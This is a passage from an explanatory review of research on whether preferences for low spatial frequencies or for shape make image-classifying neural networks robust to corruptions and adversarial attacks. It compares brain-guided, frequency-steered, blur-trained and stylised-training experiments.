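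They compared the geometry of each network's 512-unit last hidden layer with that of V1, V4 and TO in one volunteer, using networks guided by each of these regions as a reference. Most steered networks stayed close to the baseline in all three comparisons. The strong mixed Gaussian condition became slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but remained far below the guided networks. The combined condition did not improve on the baseline, despite its similar frequency profile.

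Every network, including the baseline, had higher similarity scores in TO. Shao and colleagues think this is because TO already groups images by category, as a classifier must. The steered networks still had no clear advantage over the baseline in TO.

The gap between steered and guided networks has two causes besides frequency. Guided networks learned to predict this same volunteer's brain activity, so their high score is unsurprising. They also started from pretrained weights, while the steered networks in this comparison started from random ones. Comparing the steered networks with their own baseline avoids both problems and shows that a large change in frequency preference can leave the geometry nearly unchanged.

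### How much robustness per unit of frequency shift?

The difference in starting weights also makes it unfair to compare the robustness of steered and guided networks directly. Shao and colleagues therefore trained more steered networks, following the guided networks' recipe as closely as possible and starting from pretrained weights. They used the two conditions with the largest gains so far, the strong lowest-frequencies condition and the strong mixed Gaussian condition. Because pretrained networks are harder to steer, they raised the share of scrambled images in the first condition from 50% to 80% to match the second.

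Both sets still shifted towards low frequencies much further than the guided networks did:

| Networks | Low-frequency shift, compared with guided networks | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to the lowest frequencies | About twice as large | No better than any guided network |
| Steered with mixed Gaussian masks | Up to four times as large | About equal to the LO-guided network |

The LO-guided network itself had hardly shifted towards low frequencies. Most of its robustness must therefore come from something else, unless a small shift adds far more robustness in a guided network than a large shift does in a steered one.

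The result for the mixed condition is better than "modest" might suggest. In Shao and colleagues' original guidance experiments, LO ranked above V1, V2 and V4. If the same order holds here, heavy low-frequency training made a network more robust than guidance from an early visual area did. Low-frequency steering can therefore produce a real gain in robustness, but it changes frequency preference much more than guidance does.

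A rough calculation suggests how little the guided networks' own low-frequency shift might contribute to their robustness. Suppose that robustness grows in proportion to the shift, and that the mixed network shifted four times as far as a typical guided one. The typical guided network's shift would then produce a quarter of the mixed network's gain, which equals a quarter of the LO-guided network's gain. A shift of that size would account for less than a quarter of the TO-guided network's gain, which was larger. The LO-guided network shifted only minimally, so the share for that network would be smaller still. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If the first small shift brings most of the benefit, the true shares could be considerably larger.

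## What does the steering experiment rule out?

Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' frequency shift is "likely an emergent property of learning more human-like representations" and not the main source of their robustness. In other words, they regard it mostly as a by-product. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Guided networks rely more than unguided ones on the lowest frequencies and on the human channel.
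2. Among the guided and control networks, those that rely more on these bands are more robust.
3. If this reliance produced most of the robustness, ordinary networks that acquired it in another way would become robust too.
4. Phase scrambling made ordinary networks rely more on these bands, and the low-frequency shift was larger than in guided networks.
5. These networks became modestly more robust at best, and some became less robust.
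6. The reliance therefore does not produce most of the guided networks' robustness.
7. The reliance is therefore a by-product of guidance.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the shift alone does not produce the full gain, since no steered network matched the TO-guided one. It also provides fairly good evidence that the low-frequency shift contributes little, at least when researchers produce it with altered training images. But it does not show that the shift plays no part in guided networks, because Shao and colleagues did not prevent any guided network from shifting. Calling the shift a by-product, as step 7 does, would require evidence that it plays no part in those networks.

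### Is the shift in guided networks real?

The evidence that guided networks shift comes from attacks, and the spectrum of an attack depends partly on the network's architecture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the gradients of a ResNet-50 contain a lot of fine detail that comes largely from max-pooling, an operation that shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so this detail does not depend on learning. The gradient predicted changes in the network's output almost as well after the fine detail was filtered out. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) propose that the small filters of convolutional networks also push attacks towards high frequencies.

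Architecture is unlikely to explain the differences between guided and unguided networks. All of them are ResNet-18s, and Shao and colleagues subtract the baseline's profile from each network's, which removes any architectural effect the two share equally.

There is also evidence of a low-frequency shift that does not involve attacks. Li and colleagues (2023) made hybrid images that combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and recorded which object a network named. They varied the frequency that divides coarse from fine until both answers were equally likely. A lower dividing frequency at this point means the network relies more on coarse structure. The dividing frequency was 37% of the highest frequency in the image for a network trained to imitate mouse V1, compared with 53% for an ordinary network. For a network trained to imitate monkey V1, it was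 38%, compared with 43%.

Hybrid images divide spatial frequencies at only one point, so they cannot reveal a preference for a middle band, such as the human channel. Critical band masking, the noise test that Subramanian and colleagues used, could reveal one, but Shao and colleagues tested the guided networks only with attacks.

The correlations are the main reason to suspect that frequency matters in these networks. If they were artefacts of the attacks, or of comparing only ten networks, the frequency explanation would have less support, and there would be less reason to expect steering to work.

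### Did steering produce the intended preference?

The choice of measure matters more for the steered networks. If phase scrambling changed the spectrum of the attacks but not which frequencies the networks use to recognise objects, the experiment would not have tested the frequency explanation. Still, steering towards the human channel raised reliance on that band and lowered robustness, the opposite of the pattern in guided networks, so the frequency profile and the robustness score do not simply measure the same thing.

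A more direct measure is available. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, froze a trained network and gave each grating in its input an adjustable strength. They then searched for the strengths that minimise

Σ [L(adjusted image) − L(original image)]² + λ‖M‖₁

where L is the loss, M is the full set of strengths, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones. Gratings that the network does not need fade out, because removing them leaves the loss unchanged.

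With this method, an adversarially trained network was found to rely on lower frequencies than an ordinary one, as in the attack-based studies. But the change also varied with the orientation of the gratings. Shao and colleagues' profiles combine all orientations, so two networks with the same profile could still rely on different gratings.

The human-channel hypothesis was originally about both the position and the narrowness of people's channel. Shao and colleagues showed that attacks on the steered networks put more power into the human channel, but they did not test whether the networks had become less sensitive to noise outside it. Their result therefore counts against emphasising this band, but less clearly against having a channel as narrow as a person's. The conclusion about the human channel would also fail if the released code contains the same error as the printed mask formula,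 because the networks would then have learned to use mostly the octave below it. Neither problem affects the low-frequency result.

Shao and colleagues themselves raise another objection. They used training images to change the frequency preference of the whole network, whereas neurons in even a small region of visual cortex prefer many different frequencies, perhaps because of how they are wired. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured the preferences of individual units in artificial networks by showing each network small patches of grating at ten frequencies and recording which frequency each unit responded to most.

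The mix of preferred frequencies was closer to that of neurons in macaque V1 in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The similarity score was 0.817 for a robust ResNet-50 and 0.763 for an ordinary one, and 0.790 and 0.771 for the corresponding ResNet-18s. But many units in the robust networks still preferred the highest frequencies, so a network can be fairly robust while keeping many units that respond to fine detail. Phase scrambling may not reproduce that mix, which limits the result to preferences that networks learn from altered images. The steered networks had the overall shift in preferences but gained little robustness, so this objection does not support the idea that the shift is enough.

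### Could scrambled training images hide a benefit?

Steered networks also learned from damaged photographs, so they differ from the baseline in more than their frequency preference. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) reports that training on one kind of distortion can severely reduce robustness to others. In one comparison, even the best network trained this way did nearly 10% worse than that study's baseline. If phase scrambling reduces robustness in a similar way, it could cancel a real benefit from the frequency shift.

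*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect such a drawback. Chen and colleagues combined the phases of a revolver photograph with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle photograph. People still saw a revolver, but a network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. They then trained networks on images that had the phases and label of one photograph and the amplitudes of another image. Together with other alterations to the training images, this reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 27–31% to 9–12%, depending on the network.

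Phase scrambling does nearly the reverse, keeping the labelled photograph's amplitudes but randomizing many of its phases. A network could therefore learn to rely more on amplitudes, the cue that Chen and colleagues consider fragile.

However, a general harmful effect of scrambling cannot explain all the results. The lowest-frequencies condition scrambles almost every grating in the image, yet its networks were about as robust as the baseline or more so. Filtering, which leaves no misleading phases, also did not make networks more robust, although it steered them less effectively.

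Steering towards the human channel may have reduced robustness because the networks learned to use the lowest frequencies less, rather than because relying on the human channel is harmful. Images in that condition have scrambled phases below 3.5 cpi, and robustness also fell when Shao and colleagues scrambled only those lowest frequencies in another experiment.

The combined condition was meant to address this possibility, but each scrambled image preserved only one of the two bands. Half of the scrambled images therefore still had unusable low frequencies, and none showed how the two bands fit together. A network may need both bands to learn a feature such as a body outline with the edge of a leg inside it. Guided networks could learn such features from every photograph, while networks in the combined condition could learn them only from the unscrambled ones. A mask that preserves both bands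 in the same image would be a fairer test. If networks trained with it became as robust as guided ones, that would overturn the conclusion that the frequency shift is insufficient.

The steering study's robust AUC does not correct for clean accuracy, whereas Shao and colleagues' guidance study divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Any low-frequency networks that are less accurate on clean images may therefore resist attacks better than their scores suggest. Correcting for this could make the benefit look larger, but a modest gain would become comparable to the TO-guided network's only if the difference in clean accuracy were large.

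### Gain per unit of shift

Shao and colleagues found that the steered networks shifted further than the guided ones but gained no more robustness than the LO-guided network. Weak steering therefore doesn't explain their modest gain. If the shift produced the guided networks' robustness, the steered networks should have been the most robust of all.

Data from Li and colleagues fit the same pattern. When a network imitated mouse V1, the frequency below which half of an attack's power lies fell by 29%, and the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network rose by 131%. When a network imitated monkey V1, the frequency fell by only 3% and the perturbation size rose by 37%. The monkey-guided network therefore gained about two and a half times as much robustness per unit of frequency shift. This ratio is only rough because the two networks had different architectures and training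 images, but it suggests that guidance can improve robustness without much of a shift toward low frequencies. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that do not lie at low frequencies.

This argument assumes that robustness rises roughly in proportion to the shift. If shifts of 1, 2 and 4 units instead added 8, 10 and 10 points of robustness, 8 of the 10 points gained by a guided network with a shift of 1 would come from the shift, even though a steered network that shifted four times as far also gained only 10. Robustness could also fall once the shift grows too large. Li and colleagues found such a peak for corruption robustness, where both too little and too much blurring reduced accuracy on damaged images.

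The results at different doses make both possibilities less likely. Networks trained from random weights shifted even further than the pretrained ones in the comparison with guided networks, and they were more robust after the strong dose of lowest-frequency training than after the weak dose. Robustness was therefore still rising at very large shifts, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak. If most of the benefit came with the first small shift, the weak dose should have produced nearly all of it, but it produced less than the strong dose. The harm from scrambling also grows with the dose, which blurs this comparison somewhat.

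The human-channel result does not depend on proportionality in the same way, because both doses made networks less robust. A benefit could exist only at shifts smaller than those the weak dose produced. That is possible, since guidance changed the profiles fairly little, but no direct evidence supports it.

### Where to look and what to extract

Shao and colleagues suggest that steering teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not what to extract from them. Karantzas and colleagues showed how different these can be by finding the few frequencies that a network needed to classify individual photographs. When they kept only those frequencies, the network still classified every image correctly, but people saw only texture-like patterns. When they removed those frequencies, people could still recognise the object, but the network's accuracy fell to 54%. Knowing which frequencies a photograph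 contains is therefore not enough to predict what a network or a person will recognise in it.

This explanation supports the conclusion that a frequency shift is not sufficient for robustness, but it weakens the case for calling the shift a by-product. If guided networks have learned robust features that lie at low frequencies, they may need to rely on low frequencies to use those features. The shift could then add a lot of robustness in a guided network even if it adds little in an ordinary one.

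In that case the shift and guidance would interact. Shao and colleagues steered only ordinary networks, so their experiment measures what the shift adds without guidance, not with it.

Step 3 of the argument, the prediction that ordinary networks with the same shift will become robust, therefore requires this interaction to be small. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes the assumption of no interaction as very strong. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) distinguishes whether a treatment works through a mediator from whether it changes the mediator's effect. Shao and colleagues' explanation implies that the treatment might change the mediator's effect here, because looking in the right place should help more once a network has learned what to extract.

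A strong interaction would disprove the claim that the shift contributes little in guided networks. The shift still would not be sufficient by itself, because unguided networks would lack the features that make it useful.

Shao and colleagues also describe how the shift could arise as a by-product. A network learning to separate categories should come to favour features that differ between objects but stay stable when an object moves or turns. Coarse shape is such a feature, and much of it lies at low frequencies. This explanation is plausible, but a preference that arises this way could still help protect the network.

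### Other networks and other brains

All the steered networks were ResNet-18s trained on the same 50 categories. Muzellec and colleagues' results on max-pooling are a reason to repeat the experiment with other architectures, because a network that shrinks its layers differently may start with a different frequency profile and respond differently to steering. A different result would limit the conclusion to certain networks.

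The reliance on one volunteer's brain data affects the results that involve the guided networks, including the correlations and the comparison of gain per unit of shift. The steered networks learned without any brain data, so their small gains and losses relative to their own baseline do not depend on which volunteer was scanned.

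## What do other experiments on frequency preference find?

Before the 2026 steering study, researchers had given networks a preference for coarse image structure in several other ways, and some reported much larger gains. Protection against attacks ranged from none to nearly as much as adversarial training provides. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers imposed the preference and how strongly they attacked the networks.

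### The low-frequency hypothesis

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) proposed that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they depend on fine detail, which is less robust than coarse structure. In 2023, Li and colleagues used the same idea to explain why networks trained on mouse and monkey recordings resist attacks. They attribute the gain "partly" to a preference for low frequencies in their abstract, but "mainly" to it in their discussion.

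The preference may come from the animals' vision. Li and colleagues converted published measurements of single neurons to the scale of the photographs used in the experiments. Neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and those in monkey V1 about 16.3, which fits the weaker frequency shift in the monkey-guided network.

To find out how general the preference is, they examined public networks trained without brain data. The CIFAR-10 networks included six ordinary ones, seven trained to resist attacks and two trained to withstand corruptions. As with the brain-guided networks, they measured the frequency spectrum of attacks on each network and its responses to hybrid images. By both measures, the robust networks relied on lower frequencies than the ordinary ones. It also tended to take larger perturbations to fool networks whose attacks were lower in frequency.

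The pattern was less consistent for ImageNet. Two adversarially trained networks preferred low frequencies but did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted photographs, perhaps because they were less accurate to begin with. Li and colleagues concede that a simple contrast between low and high frequencies describes networks for larger images less well, and that some robust features in those networks may not be coarse.

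### A blurring layer in front of the network

These comparisons are correlations. For a more direct test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a fixed blurring layer in front of it. They report robustness similar to that of the specialised methods. They also varied the blur from 1 to 3 pixels and plotted accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs against the networks' frequency preference. Most of the other networks lay close to the resulting curve, except those trained specifically to withstand corruptions.

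The layer does more than change what the network learns, because the attacker has to work through it. If B is the blur and f the network behind it, the attacker's gradient is

∇ₓL(f(Bx), y) = Bᵀ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = Bx

The gradient is therefore blurred too. A blur of 1.5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 photograph passes about 6% of a grating at 8 cycles per image. If an attacker adds that grating at a strength of 4/255, only about 0.25/255 reaches the network. The gradient at that frequency shrinks by the same factor, so PGD makes coarser changes instead.

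This protection doesn't depend on gradient masking, since the gradient correctly shows that fine changes have little effect. But the layer would weaken fine perturbations even if the network behind it had no preference for coarse structure. It would also make the attacks coarser, so the attacks' spectrum can't show whether the network itself has changed.

A cleaner test is to filter the training images and then attack the network without the filter. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 photographs that contained only the lower half of the frequency range. These networks classified 91% of filtered photographs and 92% of complete ones correctly, so they gained almost nothing from fine detail. Under PGD with a limit of 8/255, their accuracy fell to 0.05%, compared with 52% for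 an adversarially trained network. The attacks now targeted the low frequencies that the networks relied on.

The adversarially trained network also made better use of coarse structure. When Huang and colleagues kept only frequencies up to about 4 cpi, it classified 58% of photographs correctly, compared with 45% for the network trained on filtered images. On complete photographs, the network trained on filtered images was more accurate. This supports Shao and colleagues' suggestion that a network can use the right frequencies without learning the right features.

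### Blurred, developmental and foveated training

Blurring only some of the training images leaves fine detail available in the rest. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight architectures on a mixture of sharp and blurred greyscale ImageNet photographs, then tested them without any blurring layer. Shao and colleagues later adapted this mixture for their strong mixed Gaussian condition. After this training, the networks' units preferred lower frequencies, but in most of the networks they also responded to a wider range of frequencies. The networks also relied more on shape and predicted activity in early visual areas better, so frequency tuning was one of several traits that changed.

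Accuracy improved on 14 of 19 types of corruption. The gains were largest for blur and random noise, but heavy blur training did not help with fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) also found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images made networks tolerant of blur. Showing the blurred images first, to mimic the blurry vision of infancy, helped little.

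In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated infancy in more detail. Their training images gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, they used the Fourier transform to split each photograph into gratings and deleted those weaker than a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated child aged.

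They then trained networks with only one of the three changes. Contrast accounted for most of the robustness to both corruptions and attacks. Blur alone helped mainly with blurred and compressed images. This fits poorly with the low-frequency hypothesis, but the contrast step also affects frequency. The strongest gratings in natural photographs are mostly coarse, so a threshold on strength removes a lot of fine detail. Unlike a blur, it keeps fine gratings that are strong and deletes coarse ones that are weak. The network may have become more robust by learning to rely on strong structure, much of which is coarse.

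Foveated images imitate human vision, which is sharp only near the point of gaze. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, blurred photographs and reduced their colour increasingly with distance from a chosen point. They also added random noise during training. At test time, they still foveated the images and combined the network's predictions from five points of gaze. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose from 34% to 39%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 70% to 61%.

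When Shah and Raj removed one component at a time, they found that the noise contributed most to adversarial robustness, followed by the graded blur. A uniform blur of 10.5 pixels, nearly the strongest used in the foveated images, improved robustness very slightly, so the loss of fine detail explains little of the gain. The graded blur did have some effect of its own. In a test that adds random noise and certifies how much an image can change without changing the prediction, foveated networks trained without noise had more than half the certified accuracy of those trained with it.

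### Smoother filters and coarser gradients

Other researchers changed the network directly. The first layer of a convolutional network passes small filters over the image, and a smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, responds weakly to fine detail. Haohan Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smooth filters. Their paper *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) smooths the filters of a trained network by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its neighbours. At ρ = 1, the centre of a 3 × 3 filter becomes the sum of all nine weights.

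Wang and colleagues smoothed a trained network's filters without retraining the later layers, which had learned to work with the original filters. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 86% to 63%, and robustness rose a little. Smoothing the filters of an adversarially trained network made it less robust to perturbations of 8/255, the limit used in its training, but more robust at 23/255. They concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

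Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, acted on the same gradient that an attacker uses. They applied the Fourier transform to it and computed, for each row and column of the result,

B = Πᵢ Mᵢ^αᵢ

where Mᵢ is the strength at frequency i, and the exponent αᵢ falls evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. With three frequencies of strengths 4, 2 and 1, B is 4¹ × 2⁰ × 1⁻¹ = 4. Reversing the strengths gives 0.25, while doubling them all leaves B at 4, so B measures only the balance between coarse and fine. They summed B over the rows and columns and added a penalty to the training loss that was smaller when this sum was larger.

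The table compares accuracy under PGD-type attacks for each method, in order of the attack's size limit:

| Study | What changed | Filter in place during attack? | Limit | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong | Some training images blurred | No | 0.26/255 | 14% → 20% |
| Lu and colleagues | Blur, contrast and colour during training | No | 0.26/255 | 11% → 39% |
| Shah and Raj | Foveated images, with noise in training | Yes | 1/255 | 0% → 18–22% |
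| Wang and colleagues | First-layer filters smoothed | Yes | 8/255 | 0.3% → 9% |
| Huang and colleagues | All training images filtered | No | 8/255 | 0% → 0.05% |
| Chan and colleagues | Gradient penalty alone | No | 8/255 | 0% → 0% |
| Chan and colleagues | Gradient penalty added to FGSM training | No | 8/255 | 0% → 46% |

The gain of 46 percentage points is weaker support for the low-frequency hypothesis than its size suggests, because the same penalty did nothing without adversarial examples. A network trained on one-step FGSM attacks can learn to resist those attacks but still fail against PGD. This happened to the network trained without the penalty, which had 85% accuracy under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. The penalty seems to have prevented this failure, so that training on FGSM examples worked nearly as well as training on PGD examples, which gave 50%. GradAlign, a method that keeps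 the gradient's direction consistent around each image, improved FGSM training equally well, giving 47%.

The result still illustrates an interaction, because a change in frequency preference that adds nothing to an ordinary network made a large difference when combined with another training method. Something similar could happen in guided networks.

In a more recent experiment, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*) found that the effect depends on what the attacker knows. They studied CLIP, a family of large networks that learn to match images with captions. In one set of networks, they replaced the sharp bend in each unit's response with a smoother curve. This raised one network's ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42.

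After further training on particular tasks, networks with a stronger low-frequency preference did better on unfamiliar kinds of images and against attacks computed on other networks, but worse against PGD. A likely reason is that an attack computed on another network contains fine detail that a network that prefers low frequencies ignores, while an attacker with full access can switch to coarse changes, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The smoother units also change how sharply the output responds to any input, so the networks differed in more than frequency preference.

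### Coarse corruptions and coarse attacks

Even for ordinary image damage, a low-frequency preference helps only if the damage is fine-grained. Random noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast alter coarse structure. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2019 study by Dong Yin and others found that adversarial training and training on noisy images made networks more resistant to fine noise but more vulnerable to coarse corruptions. Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same trade-off. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

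| Network | Fog | Altered contrast | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 75 | 49 |
| Ordinary, with low-frequency penalty | 87 | 73 | 54 |
| FGSM-trained, pushed towards high frequencies | 67 | 51 | 63 |
| FGSM-trained | 63 | 44 | 69 |
| FGSM-trained, with low-frequency penalty | 57 | 42 | 77 |
| PGD-trained | 56 | 41 | 75 |

Shifting the FGSM-trained network's frequency preference in opposite directions had opposite effects on its corruption robustness, which is good evidence that the preference influences robustness. The effect on the overall score depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes. Networks that rely on coarse structure will have an advantage on a benchmark with many kinds of noise, but not on one with many kinds of weather.

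Attackers can also restrict themselves to coarse, low-frequency changes. Chan and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Yash Sharma and others in which adversarially trained networks were as vulnerable to these changes as ordinary networks. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, cites other work in which adversarial training protected networks much better against fine changes than against coarse ones.

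The vulnerable frequencies also differ between sets of photographs. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks act mainly through high frequencies, and that adversarial training shifts the attacks towards low frequencies. In ImageNet networks, attacks acted through low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training. That training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. Coarse structure also matters more for classifying ImageNet photographs than CIFAR-10 ones. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet.

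These findings seem to conflict with Shao and colleagues' profiles, in which attacks on ImageNet networks had more power towards the highest frequencies. Part of the conflict arises because studies use the word "low" differently. Maiya and colleagues described images with a standard set of 64 patterns, each eight pixels wide, and called roughly the first half of them low. One of these low patterns completes one and a half cycles in eight pixels, which is 42 cpi on a photograph 224 pixels wide, in the middle of the human channel, but 6 cpi on a CIFAR-10 photograph. So a result about "low frequencies" can concern the outline of an animal in one study and the edge of its ear in another.

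Maiya and colleagues also object to using blur to find out which frequencies cause vulnerability. The opposite test removes the low frequencies, but these carry much of the information about what the object is. If robustness then falls, the network may just have become worse at recognising objects. The same objection applies to the loss of robustness in steered networks after Shao and colleagues scrambled the lowest frequencies.

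### A resizing step that made a model look human-like

An unintended low-pass filter can also make a model seem human-like. Generative classifiers use an image generator to judge which category best fits a picture. In 2023, Priyank Jaini and others found that Imagen, a text-to-image generator, agreed with people unusually well when used this way. It chose shape over texture 99% of the time, and its errors matched people's better than those of any earlier model. They suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise involved in that training, might be responsible.

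But Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes everything above 32 cpi. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, applied the same resizing, or a blur of 2.5 pixels, to the test images of an ordinary CLIP classifier. They did not retrain it:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Choices by shape | Accuracy on altered images |
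|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images resized | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Resizing the images was enough to raise CLIP above Imagen on error consistency and close most of the gap between them on shape bias. Most of Imagen's similarity to people can therefore be explained without generative training. The blur also worked for most of the other networks, although too much blur lowered error consistency again.

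Part of the gain in error consistency comes from the loss of accuracy. Two observers can make all their errors on the same images only if they make about the same number, and the blur brought CLIP down to human accuracy. Wolff and colleagues point out this trade-off. They did not test adversarial robustness, but their results show that a network can become more human-like in its errors and use of shape while becoming less accurate on damaged images.

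The best blur also fits poorly with the human channel, because it leaves a grating at the channel's centre, 39.6 cpi, with only about 2% of its strength. Viewing time may explain the difference. Wolff and colleagues used errors from people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and human vision favours coarse structure in such brief views. Subramanian and colleagues measured the channel with unlimited viewing time. A network steered towards "human" frequencies may therefore need a different band for each viewing condition.

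### Why the experiments disagree about attacks

The strength of the attack explains much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Jang and Tong and by Lu and colleagues, the attack could change each pixel by at most about a quarter of one brightness step, which is too little to store in an ordinary image file. Shao and colleagues' weakest attack allowed changes about four times as large. A network could gain a lot at a quarter of a step and nothing at one step (1/255) or more, so the benefits of blurred and developmental training may lie outside the range that the steering study measured.

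Attacks at 8/255 have the opposite problem. The smallest perturbation that worked averaged 3.09/255 (standard deviation 1.61/255) for the mouse-guided network of Li and colleagues and 1.34/255 for the ordinary network. Since 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the guided network's average, both networks would have scored close to zero at that limit. The near-zero results of Huang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues rule out strong protection from a low-frequency preference alone, but their tests could easily have missed a gain as large as the one that brain data produced.

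Among the experiments with intermediate attacks, the blurring layer and the foveated images stayed in place during the attack, and the foveated networks had also trained on noise. Shao and colleagues also used intermediate attacks, but without a test-time filter or added noise. Their modest gains are therefore a better estimate of how much a learned low-frequency preference contributes to robustness by itself, at least for ImageNet photographs and networks without neural guidance.

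## Does a preference for shape make models robust?

Noise and adversarial perturbations mostly disturb an object's surface detail and leave its outline intact, so a network that recognises objects by shape should be harder to fool. Like the low-frequency hypothesis, this idea gained support from a training method that changed both shape preference and robustness. Later experiments separated the two, at least for corruption robustness.

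### The cue-conflict test

The standard test of shape preference comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues. If the image shows a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape choice and "elephant" a texture choice. The score leaves out all other answers:

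shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

A network that makes 60 shape choices and 140 texture choices has a shape bias of 60/200 = 0.3. People scored 0.96, a ResNet-50 scored 0.22, and three other networks scored between 0.17 and 0.43. People often chose the shape even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and name the texture.

Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that chooses the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. The score can also rise simply because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

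### Stylised training

To make a network rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. As a check, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct category 70% of the time on ordinary photographs. When they trained and tested it on stylised photographs, this fell to 10%.

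A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised photographs had a shape bias of 0.81. It also coped better than the ordinary network with almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tested, including several kinds of noise, although it had not been trained on any of them. The researchers concluded that shape-based recognition makes networks more robust, and suggested that it also explains human robustness.

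Their results on ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test, fit this conclusion less well:

| Training photographs | Accuracy on clean images | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised photographs had a strong shape preference but no overall advantage. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur, on brightness changes and on JPEG compression. Its lower accuracy on clean images probably hid some of the benefit. Still, the clear improvement came from training on both stylised and ordinary photographs. This also gives the network a more varied set of images, and that variety alone could have produced the robustness.

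### Shape without paintings

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, used edge maps to separate the two explanations. They used another neural network to make these maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the boundaries in photographs. Edge maps keep an object's outlines but leave out its texture and add no painting style. If shape preference produces robustness, training on edge maps should help as much as training on stylised photographs.

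They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet categories, using several combinations of these ingredients. One set of images was edge maps repainted in the style of paintings. Another blended these edge maps equally with the original photographs, which restored the natural textures. Every network except the baseline trained first on altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs.

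For some networks, Mummadi and colleagues also randomised style inside the network while it trained on ordinary photographs. A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter produces, and its mean μ and standard deviation σ carry much of an image's style. They replaced both with random values, μ̂ and σ̂:

X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ)/σ + μ̂

This increased the edge-map network's shape choices from 155 to 193 on a set of 400 cue-conflict images.

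All the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences in robustness. The table gives their choices on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those choices, and their average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C:

| Training images | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
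|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
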